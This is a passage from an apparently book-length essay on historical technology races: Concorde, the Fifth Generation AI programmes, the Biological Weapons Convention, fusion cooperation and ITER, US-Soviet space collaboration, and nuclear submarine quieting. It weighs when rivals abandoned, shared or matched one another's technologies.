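Concorde's prospects got worse after the larger and faster Boeing was cancelled, even though it had lost a rival. Airlines had reserved supersonic aircraft partly because their competitors had, and the cancellation eased that pressure. Pan American gave up its options in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. That year the FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

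Britain and France therefore had only their own national airlines left as customers. They built sixteen production aircraft and in effect gave away fourteen of them, seven to each airline. The programme cost the public ten times its estimate, or over £100 million for each production aircraft. The airlines eventually made an operating profit, helped by very high fares and the write-off of the purchase price. A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. The remaining aircraft returned to service in late 2001, when the market was much weaker. Air France stopped flying them in May 2003 and British Airways that October.

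The United States had feared losing its lead in airliners. But airlines wanted cheaper seats more than faster ones, and Boeing already had the subsonic 747, which carried more than three times as many people as Concorde. Boeing eventually sold more than 1,500 of them. Ending the supersonic program hurt people in Seattle, where Boeing was already laying off large numbers of workers, but the United States kept its position in the industry.

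Supporters of Concorde argue that it taught British and French firms to work together and so prepared the way for Airbus, the European company that later caught up with Boeing. This argument has some merit, but Airbus succeeded with subsonic aircraft that were cheap to run, so its success is better evidence for cooperation than for supersonic flight.

Owen also reports that senior American officials pressed British ministers to cancel Concorde. Owen suggests that they may have done so to make the American programme easier to cancel too, rather than to help it. If so, people on both sides wanted to stop but could not easily do so while the other side continued. The Americans got out first partly because Congress voted their money year by year and could stop funding the programme, an option Britain had signed away.

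### Supersonic flight in 2026

The United States is now trying to bring supersonic airliners back. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the overland ban, and a year later the agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed doing so. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed the speed of sound as long as the pressure of any boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The FAA has until June 2027 to finish the rule, and its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) promised a second rule.

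One way to meet the limit is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air at low altitude, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, flew its XB-1 demonstrator this way in January 2025. NASA is instead testing the X-59, whose shape should soften the boom to a "thump". AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows the X-59 on a test flight in March of that year.

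The economics of supersonic airliners are still unproven. Boom plans an airliner called Overture that would fly at Mach 1.7, and it fired the core of a prototype engine for the first time on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). But the same core will first go into gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. Boom has $1.2 billion in orders for these turbines, and its chief executive said in a keynote reported by Aerospace America that the profits would pay for the airliner. Boom's official date for the first delivery is 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, one of its first customers, said in October that it was "not going to happen in '29" (Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers*, 2026).

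The abandonment of 1971 has lasted more than fifty years, but it may be temporary. Nobody had agreed never to build a supersonic airliner. Engineers have since found ways to reduce the sonic boom, and a company has found another business to help pay for the work.

### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

Governments had already run one race for artificial intelligence before the present one. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a ten-year project to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. The earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then microprocessors. The fifth was meant to reason, translate between languages and answer questions with an expert's knowledge, and people would talk to it in ordinary language.

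The project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, instead of following steps the programmer has spelled out. Given a list of each person's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find everyone's grandparents. Each deduction is called an inference. Computers of the time managed some tens of thousands of inferences per second, and MITI wanted between 100 million and a billion. It planned to reach that speed by building new machines in which many processors worked on a problem at once.

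Japanese firms had recently taken much of the market for memory chips from American ones, so the plan alarmed people abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and with it much of its economic power. Such fears helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money from Congress for its Strategic Computing programme. American companies pooled research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), led by a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. Japan had invited Britain to join its project, and the British sent a delegation to Tokyo in 1981 but then set up their own project, the Alvey Programme.

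| Programme | Years | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Parallel computers for logic programs; software that could use language and expert knowledge |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Faster chips and parallel machines; a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles |
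| MCC (American companies) | 1982–2000 | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from members | Shared research on chips, software, computer design and AI |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–90 | About £350 million, over half of it public | Chips, software engineering, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers |

DARPA alone spent about two and a half times as much as the Japanese project it was partly responding to. Over ten years, the Japanese project cost less than IBM, the largest American computer company, spent on research and development in a single year. The two countries did compete, but the Americans overestimated Japan, much as they had overestimated the Soviet Union during the missile gap. Their evidence was Japan's published goals and their own recent defeat in memory chips, and they mistook the goals for a forecast.

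None of the programmes came close to building a reasoning machine. The Japanese built parallel computers with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs quickly. But ordinary microprocessors were improving so fast that a specialised machine had little advantage by the time it was ready, and few customers had logic programs to run on one. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

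Relying on explicit rules was a deeper problem. Experts took years to state what they knew as rules, and the resulting systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen. DARPA's driverless vehicle could follow a test road near Denver but had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. The agency ended that effort in the late 1980s and moved money from AI applications to faster general-purpose computing. At about the same time, companies that had bought expert systems were losing interest in them.

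The programmes did train many researchers and fund work on parallel computing that others used. Fear of Japan also helped persuade Congress to relax the antitrust rules for joint research in 1984. But no country gained a lead from the programmes, and those that cut back were no worse off for it.

The rivals gave up an approach to AI but not the goal. Researchers later achieved much of what MITI had promised by using neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by people. These networks run on chips with thousands of small processors, originally made for video games, so the Japanese were right about parallel hardware but wrong about what would run on it. A government in 1992 could reasonably have concluded that the AI race was over, and it would have been right for about twenty years.

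### Biological weapons and the problem of checking

Renouncing a technology is harder than abandoning one that has disappointed, because at least some people still believe the renounced technology would work. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine itself to defensive research. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

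Nixon's government had concluded that it did not need biological weapons, because they were slow and unpredictable and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised officials, also argued that the programme was against American interests. Biological weapons might one day give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, so a nuclear power gained nothing by showing others how to make them.

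The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

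This gap existed because the Soviet government would not accept inspectors on its territory and because inspection would have been difficult anyway. Vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment and differ mainly in purpose and the quantity produced. American officials accepted a treaty they could not check because they had already given up the weapons for their own reasons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about that explanation for more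 than a decade. The biologist Matthew Meselson at first found it plausible. He later led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been and showed that those places lay downwind of the plant.

Western governments learned how large the programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's sites, but the visits dwindled and stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Members of the convention spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive work.

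Renunciation without inspection plainly did not work for the Soviet Union, but the United States kept to its own renunciation even after the discovery that its main rival had cheated for twenty years on an enormous scale. Washington responded with diplomatic pressure and more spending on defence against disease, and did not go back to making the weapons.

### When abandonment held

Whether a country stayed out of a race depended mostly on what it expected to happen if its rival carried on. Congress could accept a European Concorde, and American generals could accept Soviet germ weapons as long as the United States had nuclear ones, so the United States could quit both races without its rivals quitting too. In 1962 Britain believed it would lose a whole industry if it stayed out, so it joined the Concorde project even though its Treasury did not think the project would pay.

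The reason for quitting also had to hold up as the rival made progress. Concorde's commercial failure made the American decision to quit look better every year. In AI, however, the case for staying out collapsed once neural networks began to work.

Projects were easier to abandon when they could be stopped early and without serious penalties. Annual budgets gave Congress a chance to stop the 2707 before it flew. British ministers tried to cancel Concorde, but a treaty signed with France two years earlier had removed that chance. This bears on the third question of the coherence test, whether supporters of an ending would accept the means of reaching it. Many people in London wanted to abandon Concorde but would not accept a lawsuit and a quarrel with France to do so.

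Good information about rivals mattered much more to a country that would stop only if they did than to one that had its own reasons to stop. Concordes could be counted at any airport, but outsiders could not count the Soviet Union's weapons laboratories. A country that stopped only because the Soviet Union had promised to would have relied for twenty years on a promise that the Soviet government was breaking.

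## Joint projects: fusion and space stations

Rivals who build a technology together have people inside each other's programmes. Such access would have made it much easier to find out what Soviet biologists were doing in the 1970s. The two largest joint projects of this kind are ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, and the International Space Station.

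People often use "joint project" for looser kinds of cooperation too. Rivals can exchange results while each runs its own programme, or they can stage a single joint event, such as a handshake in orbit. In a January 1964 report, NASA advised President Johnson to seek "substantive rather than token cooperation" with the Soviet Union, but to avoid any project that "might make us dependent upon Soviet performance". It was hard to do both, because partners who each build half of a machine depend on each other to finish it.

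### Fusion in secret

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other and must collide at enormous speed to join, so a reactor would have to heat its fuel to 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and magnetic fields can hold it away from the reactor walls. Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, and in the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all kept their research on controlled fusion secret.

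British officials worried mainly that neutrons from fusion could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes a meeting where participants decided to conceal even the likelihood that such experiments could lead to fusion. Someone objected that the Americans already knew all about the work. The physicist George Thomson withdrew a paper he had submitted, and in 1951 his team moved from Imperial College London to an industrial laboratory, except for two members who changed fields.

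That year President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it spurred on both the American and the Soviet programmes, according to a history booklet from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2008). This was another mistaken race, since the rival did not have the technology.

Britain made its own false claim in 1958. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, passed a large current through a plasma so that the current's magnetic field squeezed it. In August 1957 it began to give off neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes the press conference the following January, where 400 reporters pressed John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, to say whether the neutrons came from fusion. He was cautious at first but eventually said he was "90 percent certain" that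 they did. Newspapers announced that Britain had made its own sun and outdone Sputnik.

Lyman Spitzer, who had founded the American programme, pointed out in Nature that ZETA's plasma, at about five million degrees, was too cold to produce the neutrons according to theory. Less than four months after the press conference, Harwell admitted that instabilities in the plasma, rather than its overall heat, had produced at least 95% of them.

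The fiasco showed what can happen when few outsiders can check a result. Governments had begun to open up fusion research before it, though ITER treats it as the event that brought the research out of secrecy. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet atomic project, had persuaded his government that fusion power was purely peaceful and that cooperation would help. In April 1956 he astonished the scientists at Harwell by lecturing to them on secret Soviet experiments. Britain and the United States had also released most of their own findings before they announced, on 30 August 1958, that they would release the rest.

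Two days later about 5,000 scientists met in Geneva for a UN conference on atomic energy. The Americans brought four real fusion machines. Delegates discovered that the three countries had tried much the same things and run into much the same problems. Secrecy had mostly kept each country from learning that its rivals were stuck too. Afterwards an IAEA official wrote to his director that industrial fusion was "very far away", and that sharing information and coordinating research seemed to be the only way to speed it up.

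### The British team in Moscow

Ten years later Soviet scientists took a clear lead. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Lev Artsimovich reported that the T-3 machine in Moscow had kept a plasma at 10 million degrees for 20 milliseconds. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which outside magnets and a current through the plasma together produce a spiralling magnetic field. This field held the plasma much more steadily than ZETA's had. But the Soviet team had worked out the temperature indirectly, and many Western physicists did not believe the figure.

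The Soviet team invited scientists from Britain's Culham laboratory to check. They arrived at the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. They fired a laser through the plasma and collected the small amount of light that the plasma's electrons scattered. A moving electron changes the wavelength of the light it scatters, so hotter plasma, whose electrons move faster, spreads the light over a wider range of wavelengths. The amount of scattered light also shows how many electrons there are.

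Their results appeared in Nature that November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). The electron temperatures were 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, roughly 1 to 12 million degrees, and the laser readings agreed with the other methods wherever the team could compare them. UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* says this was far hotter than in any earlier fusion machine. Princeton University converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak within months, and most other laboratories eventually followed.

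The Soviet scientists gave away some of their lead by letting a rival in, but without an outside check few people abroad would have believed they were ahead, particularly after ZETA. The visit was still only an exchange of results, since each country went on building its own machines.

### How ITER works

In 1973 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion. From 1978, American, Soviet, European and Japanese scientists met several times a year under the IAEA to plan a large tokamak. Weston Stacey, who led the American team, thought the collaboration worked well for everyone and told The Christian Science Monitor that the Soviets had contributed "their fair share of important and new ideas" (*Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars*, 1985). But no government had committed to building anything, and according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*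 the project never reached the actual design phase.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev gave joint fusion research the political support it needed when they met in Geneva in November 1985. They wanted to show that the Cold War was easing, and they could agree on fusion without either side giving up a weapon. The last of the thirteen points in their joint statement called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. According to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, William Martin, one of Reagan's officials, later called this "the only tangible product agreed upon" at the summit.

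The partners took 21 years to sign a treaty to build the reactor, ITER. In that time the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia took its place. The United States pulled out in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined. France and Japan competed to host the reactor. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the treaty in November 2006. ITER should produce ten times as much fusion power as the power used to heat its plasma, for 300 to 500 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity.

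The members contribute to ITER mainly by delivering parts instead of money. The European Union, as host, provides about 45% of the construction and each of the other six about 9%. The members agree on a value for each part in advance, and whoever makes the part receives that much credit, whatever it costs. The United States supplies the central solenoid, the tall magnet that drives the current through the plasma. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) reports that all of the solenoid's components have reached France.

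Every member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a reactor, so the partners often split up the most demanding parts. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnets that surround the plasma and Japan made nine. The plasma chamber has nine sectors, five from Europe and four from South Korea. Each member may also use knowledge from the project in its own publicly funded fusion research. A single contractor would probably have built the machine faster and more cheaply, but then only one country would have learned how to build one.

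Dividing the work this way makes mistakes harder to fix. Parts from different continents have to fit together within millimetres, and when the edges of some chamber sectors turned out to be the wrong shape for welding, the project spent years on repairs. Dividing the work also makes the total cost hard to determine, because each member keeps its own accounts. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, while ITER's managers kept their estimate of about $22 billion.

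Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the project's delays and cost increases. By 2010 the estimated cost had reached about €15 billion, and the 2024 plan added another €5 billion. The date for producing a first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. The 2024 plan dropped that early test and scheduled research to start in 2034 with a more complete machine. In ITER's presentation of the plan, the magnets reach full power in 2036, and the reactor starts using deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen needed for its main goal, in 2039.

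Work has gone better since then. ITER's director-general reported that by January the project had done 3% more construction work than planned and spent about 13% less on it than budgeted (Barabaschi, 2026, *ITER*). Workers installed the fifth of the nine chamber sectors in May. The partnership has also survived the war in Ukraine. Russia shipped one of the large ring magnets to France several months after its 2022 invasion.

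### Fusion becomes a race again

As ITER fell behind schedule, others began to think they could reach its goal first. Better superconductors made much stronger magnets possible, which allowed tokamaks to be much smaller. By mid-2025 investors had put nearly $10 billion into private fusion companies, most of them American. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak near Boston that should release more fusion energy than its plasma absorbs. Another company, Helion, has promised to sell electricity to Microsoft from 2028.

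China, still a member of ITER, is also building its own fusion machines. In January 2025 scientists in Hefei kept a plasma going for almost 18 minutes, a record that a French tokamak broke a month later. The Hefei scientists are building another tokamak nearby and hope to finish it in 2027. In July 2025 China set up a state fusion company with 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of capital.

American politicians now talk about fusion much as they talk about AI. In 2025 a commission whose chairs included a Democratic and a Republican senator warned that China could take the lead, and asked for $10 billion in public money so that the United States would win. A US official had estimated that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the US federal fusion budget.

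Barabaschi (2025) argues that the growth of these programmes makes ITER more important, and the companies do rely on decades of shared tokamak research. But the treaty covers what members learn by building ITER, and members can keep secret what their companies learn from their own machines.

### Kennedy's offer

President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon at the United Nations in September 1963. He had already suggested it privately to Khrushchev when they met in Vienna in June 1961. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev first refused, then said "Why not?", and then decided that disarmament had to come first.

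The 1963 offer got into the speech almost by accident. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* quotes the memoirs of Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who needed something dramatic, had forgotten about Vienna, and put the idea into an early draft to see what would happen. Kennedy approved it quickly and seems to have meant it. On 12 November, ten days before his death, he ordered NASA to prepare proposals for working with the Soviets, including on lunar landings. The memorandum survives in the CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)* (1963).

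The offer had already met opposition at home. Congress had been paying for a race, and some of Apollo's supporters felt betrayed. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human space flight, told his staff that he would sooner cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any country unless Congress consented (DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* prints the text).

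According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev was initially interested because he hoped a joint flight would save money and protect Soviet prestige. The Soviet missile forces firmly opposed it. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson, and he lost power in October 1964. Historians know his views mostly from Sergei, so it is hard to say how close he came to accepting.

Even willing leaders would have had trouble sharing the work. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated at the time that combining American and Soviet hardware would delay a Moon landing well into the 1970s and cost more. In its 1964 report, NASA considered exchanging information about landing sites and identified a further problem. As long as both countries wanted to land first, one that was well ahead would have little interest in what the other knew. If the two were close, the information might decide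 the race, and each would want to keep it.

### From Apollo-Soyuz to the space station

After Apollo 11, many people in Congress expected the Soviets to cooperate rather than fall further behind in a race they had lost. The Soviets would not admit they had been racing, but they accepted an American proposal in May 1970 to develop a common docking system, so that each country could rescue the other's crews. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, which Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1985, reaches no firm conclusion about why they accepted. Possible reasons are that Soviet crews had been having trouble docking and that relations between the two governments were improving.

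On 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and for two days the crews visited each other and ran five joint experiments. NASA spent $214 million on the mission and used another $100 million worth of equipment left over from the Moon programme. Critics called it a "costly space circus" and pointed out that Apollo would never fly again, so it had no use for a new docking system. They were right that the mission was mainly symbolic, although Russian engineers later adapted the docking system for American space shuttles.

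Both countries wanted to continue, and in 1977 they agreed to study a flight in which a shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut space station, perhaps in 1981. By 1978 the White House had doubts about another spectacular mission with a government it was criticising over human rights, and the plan faded even before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In 1982, after Poland's government declared martial law, the United States let the whole space agreement expire. Only the small projects were unaffected by politics, though the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) describes cooperation in these years as seemingly untouched by it. In 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite carried American medical instruments. Either government could drop the large projects with little harm to itself, because nothing it was building depended on the other.

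This changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under a June 1992 agreement, seven American astronauts lived on Mir, the Russian space station, for a combined total of nearly 1,000 days. In December 1993 the United States and its partners invited Russia to help build the International Space Station.

Leon Fuerth, who helped design the American invitation to Russia to join the space station, called the arrangement a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) lists three American motives. The United States wanted to give Russian rocket engineers civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to hostile governments, to get money to Russia's new government, and to save its own station. In June 1993 the station had survived a House vote by 216 to 215. A year later, after Russia had joined, the margin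 was more than a hundred.

In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar asked specialists on Russia whether the partnership had worked. Several thought it had helped turn a secretive military industry towards civilian customers. NASA paid for the assessment, and it came early. But the station's later history supports a narrower claim, that the partnership would last. The Russian section provides most of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar panels provide most of the power. From 2011 to 2020 NASA had no way of its own to launch astronauts and bought seats on Soyuz. This was the dependence that NASA had warned Johnson about, and it is one reason the two countries kept running the station together after 2022.

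China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special clearance, because members of Congress feared espionage and the loss of missile technology. Keeping China out may have protected some secrets, but it did not stop China from building its own station, Tiangong, between 2021 and 2022. In 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to visit Tiangong.

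### Does the race have to be over first?

The space cases suggest that rivals work together only once winning no longer matters. The offer of a joint Moon mission failed while both sides still hoped to win, Apollo-Soyuz followed the American landing, and Russia joined the space station when it could barely pay for its own programme. Fusion fits this pattern less well.

| Attempt | State of the race | Military value | Result |
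|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Moon landing, 1963 | Undecided, with the United States probably ahead | Some, through rockets | None |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Decided | Little | One flight |
| International Space Station, 1993 | Over, because one rival had collapsed | Considerable, through Russian missile skills | A station with crews aboard since 2000 |
| Opening of fusion research, 1958 | Undecided, with nobody near a reactor | Less than governments had feared | Exchange of results |
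| ITER, 1985 to 2006 | Undecided | Little | A shared reactor, still unfinished |

Nobody had won the fusion race in 1958, 1985 or 2006, and the prize, a nearly limitless source of energy, was worth more than reaching the Moon first, so the claim is wrong if it means that someone has to win first. A weaker version, that rivals can share work when none expects to win soon, holds up better. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller doubted that fusion power would be practical before the end of the century, so a government that shared its results gave up nothing it could use within a decade. Governments and investors started talking about a race again when they came to believe that a power plant might be ten or fifteen years away.

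Cost probably mattered as well. By the 1980s the next useful tokamak looked too expensive for any one country. The stronger magnets that brought fusion power closer also made the machines cheaper. The effect of cost is hard to separate from the effect of a distant payoff, because expensive projects also tend to take longer to pay off.

Low military value made it easier for countries to cooperate on fusion, but it doesn't seem essential to joint projects. The United States brought Russia into the space station partly to keep dangerous Russian rocket skills from reaching other countries. That worked because Russia was a weakened rival that needed the money. In the same decades, the United States treated China's rocket skills as a reason to keep China out.

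## Parity: nuclear submarines and arms treaties

Britain and France each have a few hundred nuclear warheads and have not tried to match Russia's several thousand. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START treaty, explains in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the two countries sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences and built no more than that. They have parity with Russia in the sense that their forces are large enough for this purpose, despite being far smaller.

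Parity can be tacit, when each government decides for itself that it has enough, or rivals can agree to it in a treaty. Tacit parity can hold even when forces are very unequal. A treaty has to cover things that someone can count, and politicians then have to defend the numbers at home, where having fewer than the rival looks like defeat.

### The race to build nuclear submarines

The American submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power on 17 January 1955. Earlier submarines ran on diesel engines, which need air, and could stay submerged only as long as their batteries lasted. A reactor needs no air, so Nautilus could travel fast underwater for weeks. It could outrun the homing torpedoes of the day, and in one of its first exercises it made mock attacks on 16 ships.

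The first Soviet nuclear submarine, K-3, followed in July 1958, and the Soviet navy put 55 into service over the next ten years. The United States sold Britain a reactor for HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1963, and later sold it missiles. France's first boat entered service in 1971, China's in 1974 and India's in 2016.

Noise became the measure of the contest because sound is the only signal that travels far through seawater. Nuclear submarines did not have to come up for air, where radar could find them, but the early ones were loud. Their cooling pumps ran constantly, and each pump, gear and propeller made a steady tone at its own frequency. The US Navy's SOSUS system picked up sound with lines of microphones on the seabed and split it into narrow frequency bands. Random ocean noise averages out within a band, so a steady tone stands out even when the submarine as a whole is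 much quieter than the sea around it. In 1961, SOSUS stations on the American east coast tracked one of the navy's own submarines all the way to Britain. The next year, a station in Barbados detected a Soviet submarine passing between Greenland and Britain.

A quiet submarine also hears better, because its own machinery drowns out less of the sound around it. It can therefore find a louder opponent first and follow it unnoticed. From the early 1960s, American designers mounted machinery on cushioned platforms that kept vibrations from reaching the hull, and reduced the remaining sources of noise one by one.

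The American lead lasted about twenty years. The US Navy kept expecting the Soviets to make their submarines quieter, and as late as 1976 it was surprised by how loud the new ones were. The Victor III, which entered service in 1978, was much harder to find than the Americans had predicted. By the mid-1980s the Akula class was about as quiet as many of the American submarines then at sea.

### Spies, machine tools and engineers

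Americans blamed much of this on a spy. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He spied for almost eighteen years, eventually with the help of a friend, his brother and his son. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he supplied settings for a naval cipher machine in January 1968, the same month that North Korea captured an American ship with one of the machines on board. The Soviets could then read American naval messages until the United States replaced the system.

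Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, called the probable damage very serious but "not catastrophic", and thought anything Walker had passed on about missile submarines was out of date.

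It is harder to show that Walker caused the quieting. In *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, Rule (2013) points to a fast Soviet submarine whose design was complete by 1975. The Soviet navy then cancelled it because quietness had become a higher priority than speed. Rule considers this an obvious reaction to Walker's information about how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. The timing fits, but the account of the cancellation that Rule quotes does not mention Walker.

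The other suspected cause was a set of machine tools. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines, each two storeys high, that could shape propellers 30 feet across. More precisely shaped propellers make less noise. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the controls. The United States and its allies prohibited the sale of machines that could cut along three or more axes at once. These had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they had two. The allies' export-control committee, Cocom, was poorly equipped to notice the false claim. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the committee as a gentlemen's agreement with a permanent staff of about a dozen.

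King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates the installation of the first two machines to 1983. They therefore cannot explain the Victor III, which was already five years old, though they may well have helped with the Akula. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range to be much use. In September 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that the Soviets already had similar equipment from France, though Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so.

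Soviet engineers probably deserve most of the credit. The US Navy's research chief told Congress in 1965 that there was no real magic in the American technology and that the Soviets would eventually take the same steps. Walker may have persuaded them to start sooner, and the machine tools may have sped up the work. Under Huntington's rule that a lead in quality never lasts, the Soviets would have caught up even without Walker or the tools.

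### Why the better submarine stopped mattering

By then the gap mattered less than it had in 1960, because both countries had put nuclear missiles on submarines. Bombers on runways are vulnerable to a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. If both sides rely on vulnerable weapons, each has a reason to attack early in a crisis, and each knows that the other does too. A second-strike force is one that can survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return.

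The first American missile submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. Suppose a country keeps ten such submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one submarine survives. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99%, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. President Carter told Congress in 1979 that a single American submarine carried enough warheads to destroy every large and medium-sized city in the Soviet Union.

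At first, Soviet missile submarines had to cross the lines of American microphones to get within range of the United States. The Delta class, which entered service from 1973, carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles. These submarines could fire from waters close to home or near the Arctic ice, while the rest of the fleet guarded them. The Soviet Union also had well over a thousand missiles on land. American submarines were still much quieter in 1975, but the United States could not count on destroying all of these weapons at once.

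Two political scientists, Austin Long and Brendan Green, think the usual account is too reassuring. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), they argue that the Americans became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed. In the 1980s, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises the research but expects critics to object to how often words like "likely" and "could have" appear at important points. Ross adds that if second-strike forces are less safe than their owners think, the temptation to strike first returns, and a rival that finds out will start building again.

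Long and Green's evidence weakens the claim that Soviet submarines were safe. It is weaker support for the claim that an American president could have relied on sinking them, because a navy able to follow most of a fleet might not have been sure of destroying all of it within an hour. My arithmetic above also assumed that each submarine's chances were independent of the others'. A breakthrough in detection would violate that assumption by exposing every submarine at once.

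Researchers disagree about whether such a breakthrough is coming. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a combination of new technologies could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile missiles and bombers. Gottemoeller has similar fears about cheap sensors and data analysis. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the proposed methods for finding submarines and found that only one helps, using AI to process sonar signals. Sanchez expects gradual gains from it and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) argues that the same technologies will do more to protect submarines than to expose them. The outlook for submarines therefore seems fairly good, but neither Sanchez nor Stefanick settles whether missiles on trucks, which satellites can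 see, could be constantly tracked.

### Battleships and the first written ratios

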